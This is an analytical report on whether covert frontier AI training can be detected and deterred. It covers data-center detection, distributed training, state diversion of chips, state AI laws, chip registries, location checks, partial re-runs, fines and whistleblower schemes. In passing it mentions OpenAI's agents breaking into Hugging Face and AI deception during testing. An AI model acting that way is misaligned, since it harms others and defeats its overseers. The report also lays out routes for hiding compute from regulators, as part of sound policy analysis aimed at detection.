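| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone |

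The figures Koopmanschap and Barten collected are rough. The data center estimates date from 2023 and probably leave out many private and Chinese facilities. At 10 MW the list is still short enough for a determined authority to work through. For example, inspectors could visit all 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified, which have a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, but they could not visit millions of supermarkets and offices.

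Electricity records and satellite images complement each other, because a building that looks ordinary may use a suspicious amount of power. If a tenth of the buildings in an area looked like data centers from above, a hundredth used electricity in the pattern of one, and the two traits were unrelated, only one building in a thousand would meet both tests. In practice the traits are related, since a refrigerated warehouse has both large chillers and steady power demand, so more than one in a thousand would meet both.

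A developer could stay out of the records by generating its own power, but the generators would give off heat and exhaust, which is how the Memphis turbines were discovered. Monitoring network traffic probably adds little, because the heavy traffic in a training run stays inside the site. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby first.

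Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. According to the table at the start, 100,000 chips can perform 10^27 FLOP in ten months, which would reach the threshold of even the most permissive proposed ban.

### Would many small sites be safer than one?

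A developer might try distributed training, dividing its chips among buildings too small to notice and connecting them over the internet. But ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data center. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the largest successful decentralized run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale and still used specialized AI chips. Ordinary devices would be impractical for a secret project, since the post cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

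The 0.1% figure is less reassuring for the strictest ban. If a frontier run uses 10^27 FLOP, 0.1% of that is 10^24 FLOP, the threshold Scher and colleagues propose.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids distributed training and counts machines with fast connections as a single cluster. But a developer could still scatter thousands of chips in groups just below the limit of 16 H100s and, if someone found one group, deny that it belonged to anything larger. A colleague studied this problem in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), using a simulator he built to extrapolate from published experiments to larger networks. As a result, MIRI added a second limit, on memory. Any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s, would also have to be registered. By his estimate, the change nearly doubles the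 cost of a secret frontier run and requires five times as many sites.

MIRI concludes that such a network would very probably be discovered. It would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it. Most of the world's chips would already be under supervision, so the developer would struggle to collect enough. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence that led to the others.

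This argument is good for frontier training as of 2026 but weaker at the limit MIRI proposes. Without losses from slow connections, 100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 289 days, and they would fit into seven groups of 16. If those losses and the memory limit multiplied the number of groups by ten, the developer would need about 70 sites. Running them would be a nuisance, but a small and loyal staff could manage it.

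Splitting a training run across more sites makes each one harder to recognise, but it also gives the authority more sites to find by chance. These small risks add up, as they do across uses of a hidden model. Suppose inspectors had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of finding each site during the run, and finding one exposed them all. A developer with seven sites would be caught 7% of the time, and one with 70 about half the time. With 625 sites, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 289 days before any losses, discovery would be almost certain.

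### How much could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed scenario for hidden computing in July 2026. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to put their AI chips into data centers that each side can inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that customer records and the size of most data centers should let the two governments find about 98.5% of existing chips.

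AI Futures also estimated, with 80% confidence, that if China started a year before the agreement, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The Americans might well still have suspicions. The estimate assumes that both countries carry out their sides of the plan competently.

Even a 1.4% share is a lot of chips, because the world stock is large and growing. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Between 22,000 and about 300,000 of these would have been diverted, which overlaps with the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site can't be ruled out. In Plan A's scenario, the stock is about 200 million at the start of 2029. The same percentages would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million, and even 200,000 could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about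 five months.

So AI Futures expects that a competent state could secretly break every proposed compute limit. This alarms it less than one might expect, because its concern is whether the hidden project could overtake everyone outside it. It calculates that a project with so little of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world has hundreds of times as many.

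Whether that is reassuring depends on how fast efficient training methods spread. A hidden project with few chips could catch up if it learned or rediscovered ways to train with less compute. Plan A slows research into such methods for this reason. AI Futures says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Some of its readers think the danger is overstated. They argue that a government frightened enough to sign such an agreement would not want a secret project of its own, and that foreign spies would probably find one.

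Training runs become easier to hide over time because a given ability takes less compute each year. Suppose an ability takes 10,000 chips today and the compute it requires falls to a third each year, the low end of the estimates. After two years it would take about 1,100 chips, and the site would have shrunk from one that satellites usually reveal to one that resembles a hotel. Lawmakers could lower the compute limit to keep pace, but the authority would then be looking for smaller and smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to stop working eventually if the trend continues, as does Astral Codex Ten.

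### Why a company is in a different position

Most of these estimates are for a state that hides its computing from other states. Such a state can keep foreign aircraft away, and foreign investigators have no right to its electricity records, so they must rely on satellites, spies and whatever the chip sellers know. A company hiding from its own government has none of that protection, because the government can fly over the site, obtain the electricity company's records, and question suppliers and banks about a purchase of several hundred million dollars.

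Companies also have to apply for permission to build. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may give their number and capacity, the owner's name and sometimes the plans. Companies often apply through holding companies with uninformative names, but Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that a small research firm still found more than 500 American projects before completion. Those companies had a weaker motive for secrecy than avoiding prosecution, since they wanted privacy from competitors and neighbours, but their sites were also much too large to conceal for long. A company backed by a friendly government would find concealment easier, as the mining firm in Fuzhou did for several years.

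A company's main advantage is that it may not need a secret building. AI developers use enormous amounts of computing for lawful work, and outsiders know little about how that computing is divided. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the great majority of their chips from cloud companies. The terms for any particular site are often secret, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has to estimate how much computing even five of the best-known developers have.

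A developer with lawful use of a million H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in three days on all of them, or in 289 days on 1% of them. The second option would use about 10 MW at sites that together draw around 1,000 MW. Large data centers typically average between 60% and 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so the extra load would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Satellite images would show a data center that was already known, and the chip count would match the records. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company would know that they were busy, but not necessarily what they were computing.

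## Which rules could take the place of public testing?

No single rule would expose a hidden model the way tests on ordinary roads exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. California already makes large developers report on models they use only in-house, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027, but these duties only work on a developer that has identified itself. An authority could reach a developer that declares nothing only through its chips, premises or people, and most rules that would help are still proposals.

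Five conditions made the road tests work. Each has a possible substitute for a model that nobody can buy.

| What the road tests had | Possible substitute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A product outsiders could get | Reports on internal use, outside audits | Reports operate in California; compulsory audits start in Illinois in 2028 |
| A public standard | A limit on training compute | Laws use compute to decide who must report, not to forbid training |
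| An independent instrument | Chip registries, location checks, re-running part of the training | Small tests of some parts; the rest only proposed |
| A regulator with leverage | Fines, licences, control of the chip supply | Modest fines and export licences operate; licences to train are only proposed |
| An insider | Protection, rewards, leniency | Some protection operates; rewards and leniency operate in other fields |

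### Reports on models that nobody can buy

The United States briefly had the beginnings of the most useful reporting duty. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations, as well as very large computing clusters and their locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The state laws that followed require less. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy much of it, including its definitions of two terms. A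 frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| Law | Duties for a model the developer never releases | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework that covers internal use, and send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers report critical incidents within 15 days. | January 2026 |
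| New York, RAISE Act | Similar framework and summaries. Incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers must file a statement of who they are and who owns them before developing a frontier model in the state. | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar summaries, incident reports and ownership statement. | January 2027; framework and yearly audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 operations, but purely internal models are probably exempt. | August 2025; the Commission could enforce from August 2026 |

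None of the state acts expressly requires a developer to disclose that it has started a training run, how much compute the run used or how many unreleased models it has. A developer must publish the detailed report on a model only when it makes the model available to somebody else. New York and Illinois let their agencies require more information in the ownership statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that New York's financial regulator has broad authority to make rules under the state's act.

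The definitions also favour a company that sells nothing. If it lives on its investors' money, it has little or no revenue and does not count as large. It then owes no framework and no summaries of internal use. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. (A subsidiary of a rich company would not escape this way, because its affiliates' revenue counts.)

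The laws' geographic limits leave another gap. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which covers practically every major developer. But a hidden model has no users, and New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. So a company could apparently sell one model to New Yorkers and have no obligations under the act for another that it trained and used only in Texas.

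Even the incident reports might leave out a lot. Most of the incidents that the acts define as critical involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's agents caused no such harm when they broke into Hugging Face. The attack would probably have counted as critical only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

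The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower and requires earlier notice. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. But the act mainly covers models that providers put on the market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Under its preamble, the duties for models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Secret in-house research fits that description well. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice that calls for assessing serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the full report on a model is tied to its release.

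Despite these gaps, a duty to declare training runs would make violations easier to prove. An investigator would need to show only that a run was large enough to require a declaration and that nobody had declared it, not that the model was dangerous. The Japanese police in the Aum Shinrikyo case lacked a simple offence of this kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a rule can treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

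### Who checks what the developer reports?

California and New York rely mostly on developers' own accounts. Akerman, a law firm, noted that neither state had a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect trade secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, without taking notes or making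 copies. That seems a fair compromise, since the auditor can still read the secret material but can't leave with a record of it.

But the auditor's job is to check whether the developer complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. The act does not require the auditor to search for models that the developer left out. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and might notice something odd, but a developer hiding a model would presumably keep it out of the papers it handed over. Auditors of company accounts have a similar problem. In the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, they exposed about a tenth of the frauds that outsiders or employees brought to light. An auditor would have a better chance of finding a hidden model if it also received a list of the company's chips and a record of how each cluster had been used.

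A shortage of auditors is one practical objection. An earlier version of California's bill would have delayed yearly audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped the requirement. The workload looks manageable at first, because only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, though one audit can cover all of a company's models. Few legislators in Illinois were deterred by the cost. The House passed the state's bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

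A company can prepare for a yearly audit more easily than for an inspector who is there every day. Scher cites American nuclear power plants, where the regulator has stationed full-time resident inspectors since 1978. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

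Embedded evaluators would notice things that no document contains, such as a team that nobody will discuss or a cluster that is always busy. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company that invites its evaluators can limit what they see, as OpenAI did with METR's investigators. A nuclear inspector works for the regulator, so the plant can't remove them for asking awkward questions. A developer set on breaking the law is also unlikely to make such a pledge, unless it already has a public business to protect.

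### Where are the chips?

A compute limit gives the authority a standard, but the authority also needs a way to measure compute without relying on the developer's own report. It could start with a registry that records the serial number of every advanced AI chip when it leaves the factory. The chip's owner would then have to report each later sale, move or disposal. Scher and colleagues would require this for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

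Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at one site and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 30 serial numbers chosen at random, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 100 are missing, they need to ask for about 300 to have a 95% chance. The company could claim that a missing chip had broken, so the rules would have to require it to keep broken chips.

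Location checks could do some of this remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time t between question and answer limits how far away the chip can be:

$$\text{distance} \le \frac{200\ \text{km per ms} \times t}{2}$$

A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the server. A chip moved from Singapore to Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but to make it seem closer they would have to get the key out of the chip. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A bill introduced in Congress that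 year would make location checks compulsory for exported chips.

The authority learns nothing from such a check about a chip that doesn't answer. Chips break, owners switch them off, and some lawful customers keep theirs disconnected for security. If 0.1% of the roughly 20 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's data didn't answer for innocent reasons, the authority would have 20,000 unexplained chips, twice as many as are needed for a 289-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. It would have to investigate clusters of unresponsive chips, such as when all the chips in a customer's order had stopped answering.

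The registry and the location checks also can't detect a forbidden run on chips that are exactly where the owner says they are.

### Re-running part of a declared run

To find out what registered chips have been doing, an authority could ask for a full account of their work and repeat a small part of it. For a training run, this would go roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It sends the authority a short digital fingerprint of each one, and of the training data and code. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but it would no longer match if the developer altered the file later.
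2. The developer declares which data it used between each pair of checkpoints and how many operations this took.
3. The authority picks a few of these intervals at random.
4. On a small cluster that both sides trust, technicians load the checkpoint from the start of an interval and repeat the training with the declared data and code.
5. They compare the result with the checkpoint from the end of the interval. Chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so the two will differ slightly even if the developer was honest. A large difference means that the declaration was false.
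6. The authority adds up the declared operations and compares the total with what the developer's chips could have done in that time.

If the developer has falsified a share f of the intervals and the authority checks m of them, then:

$$\text{chance of catching a false interval} = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

If a tenth of the intervals are false, 22 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. In a run with 1,000 intervals, the authority would repeat 2.2% of the training. For a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs about $140 million in rented chips, this would add about $3 million, so the expense is a small objection compared with the others.

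The last step matters most for covert training, and it is the hardest to do accurately. A developer could declare one run truthfully and do another on the same chips. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s for 289 days and declares a run of 10^26 FLOP, which means the chips averaged 40% of their rated speed. If its engineers had reached 44%, it could have done a further 10^25 FLOP in secret. Repeating the declared run would reveal nothing wrong, because the developer reported that run truthfully. The authority would need to know that 44% was possible for that model on those chips.

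Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips did. They list as unsolved how to estimate the chips' achievable speed and how to handle data and code designed to fool a partial re-run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues tested a version of the partial re-run on a small scale, with image classifiers, and others soon found ways to forge the training record. Nobody has shown that the method would work on a frontier run against a developer determined to cheat.

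Trade secrets are a more serious objection here than in an audit, because the authority's cluster would have to handle the weights themselves. Baker and colleagues therefore want small clusters that both sides can guard, with software that reports only whether the check succeeded, but these clusters also have yet to be built.

### What could the authority threaten?

Volkswagen faced fines of up to $18 billion and, more urgently, needed permission to sell its next models. AI developers face far smaller fines. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can charge $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut New York's fines from $10 million and $30 million. In Illinois, a developer that fails to file its ownership statement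 owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.25% of the cost of renting chips for a 10^26 run.

The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer without sales would face a fine of at most €15 million.

A fine deters only if the chance of paying it is high enough:

$$\text{fine} > \frac{\text{gain from the violation}}{\text{chance of being caught}}$$

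If a secret model is worth $1 billion to its developer and the authority has a 30% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $3.3 billion to deter the developer. Few start-ups could pay that, so a serious ban would probably need prison sentences for the people in charge, or some way of stopping the training itself.

Control of the chip supply is the nearest equivalent to Volkswagen's certificates. Very few companies make advanced chips, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying or renting them. The authority could require a licence for large training runs and forbid manufacturers and cloud companies to serve any developer that breaks its terms. This would be a strong threat against OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, but a weak one against a developer that had already bought all the chips it needed or could get more from smugglers, as has happened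 under American export controls.

Chips could also enforce the licence. Under some proposals, they would stop working unless they regularly received fresh permission. Even a hidden cluster would stop when its permission ran out, but whoever issued the permissions could shut down a competitor or another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues warn about checks that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. For now, the proposals would also not cover the millions of chips that companies already own.

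### Paying and protecting insiders

Many of the measures discussed so far need equipment or powers that no authority has yet. Whistleblower programmes draw on what employees already know about their work, and Baker and colleagues call these programmes relatively simple and ready to use. Whether they work depends on how many accomplices the developer needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

The state laws protect some of these people. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. But a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chips during a secret training run might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. Large developers must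 also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Both acts contain this requirement, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as an Illinois improvement on California's law. The channel is of little use if the people who receive the reports ordered the violation. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

None of these laws pays a reward. The model for a reward is the American securities regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects from the offender. Scher reports that the programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 and combines rewards with anonymity and protection from retaliation. He suggests guaranteeing asylum to informants in other countries and their families.

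Copying the percentages would not be enough. Thirty percent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a year and is poor compensation for ending a career. To pay an informant $10 million at the same rate, the authority would have to collect about $33 million. It could instead pay fixed rewards from public money, which would also let it pay informants when the offender had no money left.

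A reward could matter even if its effect on each person were modest. In the earlier example of 30 people who know about a hidden model, raising each person's yearly chance of talking from 2% to 5% would raise the chance that at least one talks that year from 45% to 79%. A reward would also attract mistaken and malicious tips, so the authority would need staff to check tips against chip records before sending inspectors.

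People can report a violation only if they recognise it. A developer could falsely tell its engineers that it had declared a training run, and most would have no reason to doubt it. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, so employees can at least check whether their employer is on it. A list of declared training runs would be more useful, because engineers could look for the run they were working on. To protect trade secrets, the list could identify each run by a number that only the developer's staff and the authority would recognise.

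Companies can be insiders too. In cartel law, the first company to confess can escape punishment, so each has a reason to confess before its partners do. A developer acting alone has no cartel partners, but it may have a landlord, a chip broker and a cloud company that know or suspect what it is doing. Suppose that a data center owner earns $20 million by keeping quiet, would be fined $100 million if the authority found out, and thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody else will report it. The expected fine for staying silent is $30 million, more than the owner earns, so it does better to confess if the first to confess pays nothing. Without leniency, confessing would bring a certain $100 million fine, so the owner does better to stay silent.

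None of the three state acts offers this kind of leniency. Leniency also has a known weakness in cartel cases: companies may confess mainly when the cartel is already collapsing. If a secret is profitable, the partners might all keep it.

### Which measures reach a developer that declares nothing?

Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation RAND, used existing research and 18 expert interviews to sort the possible checks into six layers. They focused on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. The checks are meant to confirm that declared work was as the developer described it, and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centers.

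| Layer | What it could show | Would it reach an undeclared developer? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing | Only if somebody finds the chips or can make them report | Some features are common; using them this way is unsolved |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Not without a known site | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware |
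| Power meters and similar sensors, with re-running | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Not without a known site | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Yes | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and admissions | Yes, if the authority knows whom to ask | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacked files | Yes | Operates already, but others can't easily check its findings |

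Baker and colleagues say that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. For the first three, that must include a way to locate all the chips, because verifiers can't measure the power use of a building they haven't found. They also say that people could get around the chip-based layers until much more research is done. So the layers that could measure compute most precisely mainly help with developers that cooperate, and the layers that could find a secret project depend on people.

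Once inspectors have an address, they can find most of the missing evidence. Researchers need to record their experiments, so a search may turn up notes and code even if the chips have gone. Scher's precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another, with no right of refusal. No country has demanded one in nearly three decades. Doing so means publicly accusing another government, and the accuser will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. Random inspections would avoid the accusation, but they would seldom find the right building among thousands of possible ones.

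Interviews could narrow the search. Scher puts the number of people able to advance frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an authority to question a good share of them. Suppose there are 10,000 such people and 30 of them work on a secret project. If the authority interviewed 1,000 at random, it would meet three project members on average and have a 96% chance of meeting at least one. But the project members would lie, and if the interviewers could spot half the liars and wrongly suspected 5% of everyone else, they would flag one or two project members and about 50 innocent people.

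That is a heavy burden to place on people because of their profession, and some of Scher's other options, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices, go further. Baker and colleagues would apply the rules only to very large amounts of computing to limit the intrusion. Limiting it becomes harder if the legal limit falls as training gets more efficient, because a lower limit puts more people and smaller clusters under suspicion.

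Authorities could also watch the suppliers, who are fewer than the researchers. Scher suggests sting operations in which officials pose as the organisers of a secret project and try to rent chips or hire staff. A developer looking for 10,000 chips would then have to wonder whether each broker worked for the police. The method needs no new technology or declaration from the developer, but it would not catch a company that already had enough chips for its lawful business.
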